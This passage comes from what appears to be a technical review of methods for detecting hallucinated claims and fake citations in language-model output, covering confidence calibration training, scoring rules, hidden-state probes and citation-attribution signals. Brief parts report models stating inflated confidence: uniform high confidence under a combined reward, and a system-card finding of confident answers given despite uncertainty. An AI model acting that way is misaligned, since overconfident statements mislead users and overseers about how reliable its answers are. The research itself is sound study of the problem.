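Here freq_i is the share of sampled answers that contain the claim. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, ver_i is a stated confidence converted to a number, and for the smaller open models it is based on the claim's token probabilities. Setting α to 1 uses only agreement, and setting it to 0 uses only verification. The researchers chose α for each model on separate data, or set it to 0 where they had no such data, and then recalibrated the claim scores.

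They tested the method on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on TruthfulQA, some of whose questions contain false premises:

| Model | TriviaQA: α | Calibration error | AUC | TruthfulQA: α | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0 | 0.412 | 0.370 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.618 | 1.0 | 0.066 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.549 | 1.0 | 0.506 | 0.181 |
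| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.7 | 0.126 | 0.621 | 1.0 | 0.419 | 0.151 |

GPT-4o's calibration on TriviaQA was almost perfect, but its scores separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly well. A method in which one model cross-examines another was worse calibrated on TriviaQA, with a calibration error of 0.171, but better at finding errors, with an AUC of 0.747.

On TruthfulQA, all four AUCs were below 0.5, so the scores tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Abbasli and colleagues attribute this to consensus, with the models repeating a false premise in every sample and confidently verifying it. This cannot fully explain GPT-4o's result, because its α was 0 and its score did not use agreement.

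The method failed on these questions, but other figures in the study raise further doubt that shared false beliefs were the reason. A simpler method had a Brier score of only 0.027 and an AUC of 0.408 for GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. A Brier score that low without useful ranking is possible only if nearly all the answers received the same label. The near-zero error rates for the most confident answers suggest that this label was "correct". The large calibration error would then mean that GPT-4o's scores were too low, and the AUC would depend on a handful of errors.

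The two data sets also differ from lists of references. Answers contained three to six claims on average, and most of these probably elaborated on one central answer, so they would tend to be right or wrong together, whereas each reference in a list can be wrong independently of the others. TriviaQA questions usually have one accepted answer, so the study hardly tests what happens when real items vary from one answer to the next, which is the main difficulty with a broad request for references. Its calibration error of 0.006 therefore does not show how accurate such scores would be for the entries of a bibliography.

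## Training a model to state its confidence in each item

Checking for agreement requires the model to generate several extra answers to every request. A model can instead write its confidence next to each item as it answers, either in words, such as "I believe", or as a number. Zhang and colleagues' LoVeC method scores each sentence with a number because a program can read it and apply a cutoff.

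Without training, models are bad at stating their confidence in each item. The confidence scores that Llama 3 8B gave its own sentences barely tracked correctness on subjects from chatbot conversations. The rank correlation between score and correctness was even lower on other subjects, at 0.05 on PopQA (a set of people, cities, films and companies) and 0.01 on biographies. Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

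### Rewards that favour honest numbers

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a reward of one minus an item's Brier score is highest on average when the model's stated confidence equals the item's chance of being true, as far as the model can tell. If that chance is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.76, and stating 1 gives 0.60.

A reward of one minus the absolute difference between p and the truth encourages exaggeration, though it looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is 1 − q + p(2q − 1), which rises with p whenever q is above 0.5. A model that is 60% sure would earn 0.52 on average for saying so and 0.60 for claiming certainty.

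The logarithmic rule, which gives a score of ln p for a true item and ln(1 − p) for a false one, is also proper. It penalizes confident errors more heavily than the squared rule does. Raising the confidence in a false item from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6, while the squared penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98.

None of these rules gives the model information it lacks. If it can't tell the real entries in a list from the invented ones, its best strategy is to give every entry the same average score.

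### A number after every sentence

LoVeC trains Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to end each sentence with a confidence score, a whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers took 7,919 subjects from real chatbot conversations and used 80% of them for training. The model writes a paragraph about each subject, and GPT-4o rates every sentence from 0 to 10 after reading the top ten Google results. The model first learns the format by imitating its own paragraphs with GPT-4o's ratings filled in. Training then continues in one of two ways.

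In preference training (DPO), the model is trained on two copies of the same paragraph, one with GPT-4o's ratings and one with random wrong numbers, and learns to favour the first. In group-based reinforcement learning (GRPO), it writes several paragraphs with confidence scores for the same request, and training favours those with above-average rewards. The reward applies the logarithmic rule to each sentence and averages the results. Calling GPT-4o throughout this training would cost too much, so a frozen copy of the original model rates the sentences instead.

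The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. LUQ is the agreement method described earlier.

| Method | Chatbot subjects: calibration error | Rank correlation | Biographies: calibration error | Rank correlation | PopQA: calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 | 0.232 | 0.63 |
| LoVeC, imitation only | 0.151 | 0.59 | 0.261 | 0.59 | 0.278 | 0.53 |
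| LoVeC, preference training | 0.054 | 0.62 | 0.061 | 0.67 | 0.040 | 0.63 |
| LoVeC, GRPO | 0.082 | 0.63 | 0.111 | 0.69 | 0.051 | 0.63 |

Training greatly improved calibration, but the scores ranked sentences only slightly better than agreement did. Their main practical advantage is speed. LoVeC processed 792 test requests about 20 times faster than LUQ. The two methods also seem to detect partly different errors, since averaging their scores raised the rank correlation on PopQA from 0.63 to 0.70.

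Zhang and colleagues also compared reward rules by having the model score fixed text. The calibration error was 0.025 with the logarithmic rule, 0.087 with the squared rule and 0.108 with the linear rule. They attribute the result partly to the logarithmic rule being proper. The squared rule is proper too, so the logarithmic rule's heavier penalty for confident errors better explains the gap between those two. Their published code raises the reward to the power of 1.5, which makes it slightly improper. The best number to state for a sentence with an 80% chance of being true becomes 0.82, but this shift is too small to matter on an 11-point scale.

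A bigger problem is that the score is ambiguous. GPT-4o's instructions reserve ratings of 7 to 9 for sentences that are mostly correct with minor issues. An 8 from the trained model could therefore mean an 80% chance that the sentence is true, or near certainty that it contains a small mistake. For a reference, an 8 could mean that the paper may not exist, or that the paper is real but the year is wrong.

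### Confidence in claims before the answer

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents CURE, a method in which the model reasons about the request, lists atomic claims with a confidence for each, and then writes the answer. In one handwritten example, about the Haymarket Riot of 1886, the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before has a confidence of 0.4 because sources disagree about the number. The vaguer claim that police killed several has a confidence of 0.95.

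They trained Llama 3.1 8B in four stages:

1. **Imitation.** The model answers 3,000 prompts in the required format. VeriScore, a program that checks claims against search results, labels each claim. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then rewrites the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones, and the smaller model learns to imitate the corrected answers.
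2. **Format.** GRPO rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning before them.
3. **Calibration.** The model writes four answers to each of 4,000 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B corrects the confidences in the answer with the worst Brier score, and preference training teaches the model to favour the corrected version.
4. **Accuracy.** GRPO gives each supported claim 0.4 points and takes away 0.6 for any other, so a claim is worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being supported. The reward affects only the words of the claims, which protects the confidences learned in stage 3.

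The final answer uses only claims with a confidence of at least 0.8. The table compares CURE with L2RF, which rewards factual accuracy but doesn't train confidence, and with the untrained model, whose confidence comes from token probabilities.

| Test set | Correct claims: L2RF | Correct claims: CURE | AUC: untrained model | AUC: CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench (prompts that often cause errors) | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.541 | 0.667 |
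| LongFact (detailed questions) | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.591 | 0.669 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.691 | 0.676 |

CURE made the answers more accurate, but on biographies its scores were no better at finding false claims than the untrained model's token probabilities. Liu and Wang explain that the untrained model was often wrong on biographies and gave uniformly low confidence, which improves calibration. That could account for the untrained model's lower calibration error (0.124 against 0.189) but not for its AUC, because uniform scores would have an AUC of 0.5. The two systems also made different claims, and training may have removed the errors that were easiest to spot.

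Liu and Wang also tried the simpler approach of training on the accuracy reward and a Brier term together. About 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9, and the AUC on FactBench reached at most 0.621. Most claims were correct by then, so stating high confidence usually drew little penalty. GRPO also compares whole answers, and differences in which claims were correct affected those comparisons more than differences in how honestly the model stated its confidence. Stating confidence honestly would still have earned the highest expected reward, but the model did not learn to do this.

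### Scores learned from the final answer

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from Kalai and colleagues' grading rule, under which answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds a threshold t. They first put t in the prompt and varied it during training, but the model barely adjusted its behaviour. They then had the model state a confidence p and averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

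In their version, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. The model counts as answering when t is at most p and as abstaining otherwise. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

p(2y − 1) + (p − p²) = 2py − p² = y − (p − y)²

This reward gives credit for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score, which is essentially the combination that failed for Liu and Wang. It worked here for whole answers to mathematics problems. One likely reason is that each response had a single answer and a single confidence, so other claims could not obscure the effect of stating confidence honestly. The model also got many of the hard problems wrong, so constant high confidence would have lowered its reward.

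To score individual steps, the researchers had Qwen3 4B divide its solution into steps and attach a confidence and a short explanation to each. A low score marks a step as doubtful but leaves it in the solution, since deleting one step could make the rest incoherent. The training data, about 17,000 mathematics problems, contained only the final answers, so the reward needed a single confidence for the whole solution. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of combining the steps:

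- **Product.** Multiplying the confidences assumes that errors in different steps are independent. Ten steps at 0.8 give 0.11 for the whole solution, so the model can express strong doubt about the solution while every step still looks fairly safe.
- **Minimum.** Taking the lowest confidence means that the model must give at least one step 0.11 to express the same doubt, which encourages it to find the weakest step.

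GPT-5 judged the steps on 100 very hard problems. The AUC was 0.617 before training, 0.741 after training with the product, and 0.788 after training with the minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, scored 0.719. Its calibration error was lower than the minimum method's (0.130 against 0.258), but 89% of its steps were correct, and its accuracy hardly varied with its stated confidence.

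The approach suits mathematics because one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. A list of references has no final answer, and an invented entry does not make the others false. But each entry can be checked separately, so a developer could reward the model directly for the accuracy of each confidence it states.

### Telling apart the items of one answer

None of the three studies reports an AUC within single answers. Zhang and colleagues' examples show that the scores can be lower for false statements. In a paragraph about stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disease, LoVeC gave a 4 to the false statement that a lack of dopamine causes it and a 2 to the false statement that doctors treat it with antibiotics. The other sentences scored between 7 and 9.

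LoVeC's scores were less accurate for a paragraph about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a US Supreme Court case on scientific evidence. It gave a 5 to the false claim that every state had to adopt the ruling, but an 8 to the false claim that the ruling assigned the evaluation of experts to a panel of scientific advisers. The paragraph's last sentence, which scored 10, correctly assigned that role to the judge. The model had to score the false sentence before writing the true one, so it could not use the contradiction.

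Some of LoVeC's results suggest that its confidence scores partly reflect the subject as a whole. On biographies, the rank correlation after preference training was 0.66 for single sentences in fixed text and 0.78 for the average score of each biography. Averaging removes noise, so some increase was likely anyway. Hiding the scores of earlier sentences lowered the GRPO version's correlation on chatbot subjects from 0.57 to 0.43. Zhang and colleagues think the earlier scores help the model judge the current sentence. Those scores may also indicate how well the model knows the subject, or hiding them may disrupt the model because it always saw them in training.

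The mathematics result has a similar weakness. Its AUC seems to pool steps from easy and hard problems, and GPT-5 judged the steps with information about whether each final answer was right. If this made GPT-5 more likely to find errors in failed solutions, a score that only detected hard problems would have had an inflated AUC. Wu and colleagues say their training aims to distinguish between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt.

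### New subjects and lost facts

LoVeC's ranking carried over to biographies and PopQA, although the model was trained only on subjects from chatbot conversations. All the subjects in these two sets have Wikipedia pages, so the results are weak evidence about very obscure subjects. On short trivia questions, the preference-trained version had an AUC of 0.712, close to the 0.734 of an agreement method but well below the 0.859 of Rewarding Doubt, a method trained on 174,000 questions from the same collection.

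CURE also worked on Qwen3 4B, which had much less knowledge of the people in the biographies. Only 24.6% of its claims about them were correct after training, but its AUC rose from 0.513 to 0.672.

Wu and colleagues also tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, with only one confidence score per answer. The model's ability to rank its answers carried over better than its calibration. The AUC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.561 to 0.704, compared with 0.838 for GPT-5. They describe the model's calibration as comparable to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its calibration error was 0.459, against 0.307 for Grok 4 and 0.451 for Gemini. Since only 5.8% of its answers were right, an error that large means the model was still far too confident.

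LoVeC probably does not reduce factual coverage, because it adds scores without removing sentences. Llama's paragraphs averaged 134 words before training and 131 to 134 afterwards, and their factual accuracy rose from 0.72 to between 0.73 and 0.74. In the mathematics study, the two models that scored each step solved about 38% of the hard problems, compared with 36% for a model trained only to answer correctly.

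CURE removes claims, so coverage matters more there. Liu and Wang report that recall on FactRBench, which has a reference list of facts for each question, stayed close to the untrained model's. Raising the confidence cutoff lowers recall, as does raising the stage 4 penalty from 0.6 to 1.0. They plot FactRBench recall against average accuracy on the other three test sets, so the curve doesn't show how many true facts the same answers gained or lost.

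### Labels from another model

A proper scoring rule rewards agreement with the label, and in LoVeC and CURE the label comes from another language model or an automated checker. If the checker accepts a share a of true claims and a share b of false ones, the best confidence to state is

p = aq + b(1 − q)

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of true claims about famous people but only 70% of true claims about obscure people, because it finds fewer web pages about them. It also wrongly accepts 10% of false claims about either group. If a claim has a 90% chance of being true, the checker will accept it with probability 0.87 if the person is famous and 0.64 if not. A model trained to predict the checker's verdicts would therefore learn to state lower confidence in claims about obscure people, even when those claims were just as likely to be true.

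The checker has search results that the writing model lacks, so the training is not entirely circular, and even a weak checker can supply useful labels. When Llama 3 8B replaced GPT-4o as the labeler for preference training, the rank correlation on chatbot subjects fell only from 0.62 to 0.60, and the calibration error rose from 0.054 to 0.078.

GPT-4o both labelled the preference-training data and judged the results, so a model could score well by learning to match GPT-4o's judgments, including its mistakes. This is less of a concern for the GRPO results, because Llama supplied the labels in training and GPT-4o judged the test. GPT-4o also agreed well with people on a sample of 312 sentences. Its rank correlation with the average of two human annotators was 0.88, compared with 0.91 between the annotators.

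CURE used VeriScore for both training and testing, so it is more exposed to the checker's errors. Meyer and colleagues had to overturn most of their checker's "false" labels by hand, so errors can be common among the items that matter, those labelled false. The mathematics training avoided this problem because a program can compare a final number with the known answer.

### What developers report about current models

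Developers' documents from 2026 mostly count errors by answer or by question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The test measures how often a new response contains any error and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. The card's section on hallucinations gives no error rate per claim and no measure of stated confidence.

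OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark" and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%, but it doesn't explain whether these are percentages of claims, answers or something else. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford looked for the method in the system card and found "barely any details", not even the number of test items. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a note in the announcement that scores are "the maximum at any effort". Because lower scores are better on this benchmark, it is unclear which effort setting produced the 4.2%.

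A model's error rate depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* cites that older model's system card, which reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Both figures are averages, and neither shows whether the model gave its false claims lower confidence.

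Anthropic's tests of factual recall also grade answers question by question. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary, Claude Mythos Preview took the tests without web search, and each answer was graded as correct, incorrect or uncertain. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer such questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net accuracy score.

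The system card for Claude Opus 5 comes closest to addressing stated confidence. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

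## Reading invention from hidden states as the answer is written

A model needs extra training to state its confidence well in words or numbers. A probe, which is a small classifier, works without such statements. It reads the hidden states the model computes anyway, so it can score every token as soon as the model writes it.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in a token's hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1:

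p_i = σ(w · h_i + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h_i is the hidden state of token i at one chosen layer, w is a list of weights the same length as h_i, and b is a constant. p_i estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented item, so a high value means low confidence that the item is real.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose w is (2, −1, 0.5) and b is −1. For a token with the hidden state (0.2, 1.0, 0.4), the sum is 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.2 − 1 = −1.4, which gives a p_i of 0.20. For a token with the hidden state (1.5, 0.2, 0.6), the sum is 3.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 1 = 2.1, which gives 0.89.

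Training picks the w and b that minimise the binary cross-entropy over many labelled tokens:

BCE(y, p) = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

The label y is 1 for a token in an invented item and 0 for any other token. The loss is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The language model itself doesn't change.

A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, so it works only if the network already represents the difference between real and invented items in a simple form. A more powerful classifier might learn the difference itself. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason, with separate probes for the fields of a reference.

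### Labelling names, dates and citations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find false entities, such as names, dates, places and citations. An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, called a span, whereas a claim may not be complete until the sentence ends.

To get answers full of such details, the researchers started with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 requests for facts, and added LongFact++, which is about ten times as large. It contains 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for text with references throughout, and 500 questions about landmark US court cases. They avoided less famous cases because the models often refused to discuss them. Each prompt ended with an instruction to give as many specific details as possible, so the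 answers probably contain more made-up details than ordinary answers do.

Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues counted everything except "supported" as hallucinated, so an obscure but true detail that Claude could not confirm got the same label as an invention. They also told Claude to treat an entity as correct only if it fit its context, so a real person credited with someone else's discovery counted as an error.

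Half of the spans were no longer than five tokens. A random sample includes "Bissell & Labarge, 2005" and, separately, a journal name with volume and page numbers, so one reference can yield several entities. Others cover a whole clause, such as the statement that someone joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1946. Claude tended to mark these longer spans when it could not trace an error to a single name or date.

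### One score for each span

All the tokens in a span share its label, which creates a problem for training. If the span is "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the words "born" and "in" also have the label "hallucinated", although they appear just as often in front of correct years. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

L = (1 − ω) × Σ_(tokens i) a_i × BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω × Σ_(spans s) BCE(y_s, highest p_i in s)

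The first sum scores every token separately. The factor a_i is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 for other tokens, because ordinary text would otherwise dominate the sum. The second sum uses only the highest-scoring token in each span.

Suppose the three tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the year is false. If each token is scored separately, without the factor of 10, the total loss is 2.30 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 4.71, so training would push up the scores of "born" and "in". The loss based on the highest score is only 0.11, because only one token has to score high. If the year is correct, that loss is 2.30, and it becomes small only when every token in the span scores low. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and from the highest-scoring ones at the end. In testing, an entity's score is also its highest token score.

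Other research supports the idea that evidence of an error is concentrated in a few tokens. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Snel and Oh on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. The model's uncertainty about the next token identified the first token of a false passage with an AUC of about 0.8, but it was close to useless for the tokens after that. Once a model has started to write a made-up name, the remaining tokens may be easy to predict. In "born in 2002", the evidence is in the last token instead. Using the highest score of any token works in both cases.

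A longer span has more chances to score high by accident. Claude often marked long spans because they contained errors, so span length alone may have raised the measured AUC a little.

### Results on long and short answers

Obeso and colleagues also tested probes with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add small sets of weights to the layers below the probe. These weights are trained together with the probe. The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Perplexity is high when the model gave a low probability to the token it produced.

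| Test set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' training data included no answers from HealthBench or MATH. The MATH result is surprising because the probes had learned from entities, while in this test the highest token score in a solution was used to predict whether the final answer was wrong. The TriviaQA test was easier than it looks because it kept only questions that the model got right in all five sampled answers or wrong in all five, which removed the borderline cases.

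To apply semantic entropy to a long answer, the researchers cut the text just before an entity, had the model continue it ten times and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. This works badly when many different continuations are true, which probably explains part of the gap. Agreement has the same problem with broad topics.

The researchers also quoted a sentence from the model's answer in a follow-up question and asked whether it contained a hallucination. This also worked badly on long answers, where the AUC was only 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA. Training the models on such questions barely helped. The hidden states therefore contained information about errors that the models did not use well when asked.

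Adapters can make the model's answers worse. The adapter scores in the table come from a setting that only lightly penalized changes to the model. With the same setting on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model's answers to the original's only 34% of the time. A stronger penalty raised this to 53%, while the AUC on LongFact fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. A linear probe without adapters leaves the answers unchanged.

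These AUCs are pooled, so they don't directly show how well the probes separate the true and false details of one answer. An experiment on training data gives an indirect hint. Linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of trivia-trained probes on TriviaQA. Probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind the long-answer probes on LongFact, however many examples they had. This may be because a trivia answer has only one entity to score, so a probe can succeed by detecting that the question is too hard. In a long answer, it also has to respond to differences between entities.

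A probe can also score another model's text if the probe's own model reads it. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters for each of five models and tested each probe on the answers of the other four models. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the figure for the model's own answers, which suggests that the signal doesn't depend entirely on information found only inside the model that wrote the answer. Probes on larger models did better on text from all the models, though they also had larger adapters. Answers from larger models were harder to judge. A probe on Mistral Small 24B did about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's answers or on those of Llama 3.1 8B.

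### Errors in the labels

The probes were both trained and tested on labels from Claude. One person independently checked 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them, though with such a small sample the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in 100 paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The researchers warn that Wikipedia facts are probably easier to check than what models write.

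The next table applies these rates to lists of ten items. It also includes the adapter probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which caught 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact at a threshold that flagged 10% of the supported ones.

| List | Checked by | Invented items flagged | Invented items missed | Real items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 real, 4 invented | Claude | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 77% |
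| 6 real, 4 invented | Probe | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 83% |
| 9 real, 1 invented | Claude | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 36% |
| 9 real, 1 invented | Probe | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 45% |

For the list with four inventions, Claude has a 15% chance (0.806⁴ × 0.842⁶) of labeling all ten items correctly if its errors are independent. In the list with one invention, most of the flagged items are real. The probe's figures measure agreement with Claude's labels rather than with the truth, so the columns where they look slightly better than Claude's don't show that the probe is more accurate.

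Claude missed planted errors only when it didn't pick them out as entities. Those errors count as ordinary text, which the AUC leaves out. The AUC does include the real items that Claude flags by mistake. In the list with four inventions, they make up 23% of the items labelled "hallucinated". If these mistakes were random, even a perfect probe could rank the mislabelled items no better than chance against the other real ones, and its AUC would be 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.89. With fewer inventions, the limit would be lower.

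The adapter probe scored above this limit, at 0.90 on LongFact and 0.93 on LongFact++. Either Claude makes fewer mistakes on the models' answers than it did on the test passages, or its mistakes follow a pattern that the probe can learn, such as flagging obscure true details. Relabelling 224 answers with the stronger Claude Opus 4 raised the AUC by about 0.01, but two models from the same developer may well make the same mistakes.

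### Nonlinear probes and other later work

A nonlinear probe can respond to combinations of hidden-state values that a linear probe's weighted sum misses. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) compared a linear probe with a small multi-layer network (MLP) on data from Obeso and colleagues. Both probes read the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B.

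| Test set | AUC: linear | AUC: MLP | Errors caught at 10% false alarms: linear | Errors caught at 10% false alarms: MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 68.9% | 70.2% |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 17.3% | 68.9% |

The MLP's advantage on long answers is small at a low rate of false alarms, where it matters most, and on HealthBench the linear probe has the higher AUC. Liang and Wang scored single tokens instead of whole entities, so their AUCs are not comparable with those of Obeso and colleagues. They trained the MLP with a more elaborate loss, which may account for some of the improvement. Their results table gives an "accuracy" for each probe that is identical to its AUC to four decimal places, which is probably a copying error.

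*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used much more data. Gemma 3 12B wrote about 77,000 answers to LongFact++ prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search checked the roughly five million entities in them. Gemini checked each entity twice, and if the verdicts differed, the label became "insufficient information". The average answer contained 65 entities, of which 42 were supported, 15 were not and the rest were undecided.

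One probe finds where each entity begins and ends, and a second predicts whether it is false. Both use attention to learn how much weight to give each token's hidden state, instead of relying on the highest score. The second probe had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data with Gemini's entity boundaries. In live use, the first probe supplied the boundaries, and the language model had changed through further training. At a fixed threshold, 85% of the entities flagged in live use were false, but the system caught only 56% of all false entities. In an average answer, which contains 15 false entities, it would flag about ten entities, eight of them correctly, and miss nearly seven false ones.

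Prasad and colleagues also report that the probes' probabilities were well calibrated. They did not compare attention-based and linear probes on the same data, so their results do not establish that attention-based probes are better for separate items. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) found that attention-based probes had an advantage of up to 23 AUC points, but its probes give a single score for the whole answer before the model starts writing.

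Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried a harder task, which was to find the exact token where a hallucination begins. Their MLP probe on the small model SmolLM2 had an AUC of 0.90, but only 32% of the tokens it flagged were true starting points, and it found 39% of all starting points. Only about 2.4% of tokens are starting points, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many wrong flags. When a classifier took neighbouring tokens into account, 54% of its flags were correct, but it found only 23% of the starting points. Gupta and Buscaldi also found that another model's hidden states could reveal the starting points at least as well as those of the model that wrote the text, even when the other model was smaller.

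A language model trained to mark errors in text can match a probe. *SIRIN* (2026) compared the two on PsiloQA, a set of answers with the false passages marked. The probes used the hidden states of Qwen3 4B as it read the answers, because those of the original models were unavailable. The best probe had an AUC of 0.760, compared with 0.758 for Qwen3 4B trained as a judge and 0.638 for GPT-5.4 mini without such training. The trained judge was better at marking exactly where an error began and ended. A probe on the model writing the answer is still faster, because no model has to reread the text.

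### Real sources attached to the wrong claim

A reference can also mislead when its source exists. Suppose a model has two documents in its prompt, one recommending 100 mg of a drug and the other 10 mg. It writes that the standard dose is 100 mg but cites the document that says 10 mg. The fact and the source are both real but the link between them is wrong, so a probe that detects unfamiliar names would have nothing to detect.

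In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this error inside the network. They deliberately made the error themselves by citing Shakespeare's sonnets for a claim about readers' trust in citations, and said so at the end of the paper.

Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B received up to 15 documents and wrote reports in which each sentence cited one document by number. Llama 3.1 70B then judged whether the cited document supported the sentence. It judged that the document did not support the sentence for 93 of the 3B model's 301 citations and 107 of the 8B model's 572.

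The method examines the hidden state at the citation number. Each layer l adds two updates to the hidden state x:

x_l = x_(l−1) + v_attention + v_feed-forward

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, including the documents. Researchers associate the feed-forward part with facts stored during training. From these, Dassen and colleagues computed four scores:

- how similar the citation token's hidden state is to those of the document tokens it draws on;
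- how much attention goes to the very first token of the text, which they think helps the model combine information;
- the size of the feed-forward update;
- whether the two updates point in the same direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

A classifier based on all four scores had an AUC of 0.737 for the larger model and 0.715 for the smaller one. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.670 for the larger model and 0.638 for the smaller one. For the larger model, the classifier found 69% of the bad citations, but two thirds of the citations it flagged were good.

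Feed-forward updates were larger when the citation was correct. Dassen and colleagues take this as evidence that stored knowledge helps a model cite correctly, whereas an earlier view held that relying on it too much causes errors. Their account of how the two updates work together is less well supported, because the larger model's updates were more closely aligned for correct citations in two versions of the analysis but less closely aligned in the third.

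Semmar and Sanjuan (2026) found much weaker results in *Réévaluation de FACTUM*, which repeated the test on the two Llama models and added two Mistral models. The table gives AUCs, with perplexity computed from the writing model's own probabilities.

| Model | FACTUM: original | FACTUM: replication | Perplexity: replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.715 | 0.571 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.737 | 0.529 | 0.601 |
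| Ministral 3B | not tested | 0.498 | 0.575 |
| Ministral 8B | not tested | 0.477 | 0.554 |

Semmar and Sanjuan call the trends "largely reproducible" on Llama, but their figures are close to chance on the larger Llama model and no better than chance on either Ministral model. Perplexity did better on three of the four models. Differences in implementation may explain some of the drop, and Semmar and Sanjuan had to reconstruct some of the internal values for the Ministral models. But a signal that falls to around chance when another team computes it is a poor basis for warning readers about individual citations.

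The entity probes do not fill this gap. They had some training on wrong links, because Claude's labels counted real entities in the wrong context as errors. But Obeso and colleagues list false relationships between real entities as a core limitation of their method, and their main results do not separate these errors from invented names.

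## Signals for known names and for the parts of a citation

A probe can detect an invented name without showing what information it relies on. The network might encode how familiar the name is, or how well one part of a reference fits the others. To find out, researchers break hidden states into smaller components, label these, and alter them one at a time to see how the model's answers change.

### Features for known and unknown names

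A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long list:

a = f(xW_enc + b_enc)

x ≈ aW_dec + b_dec

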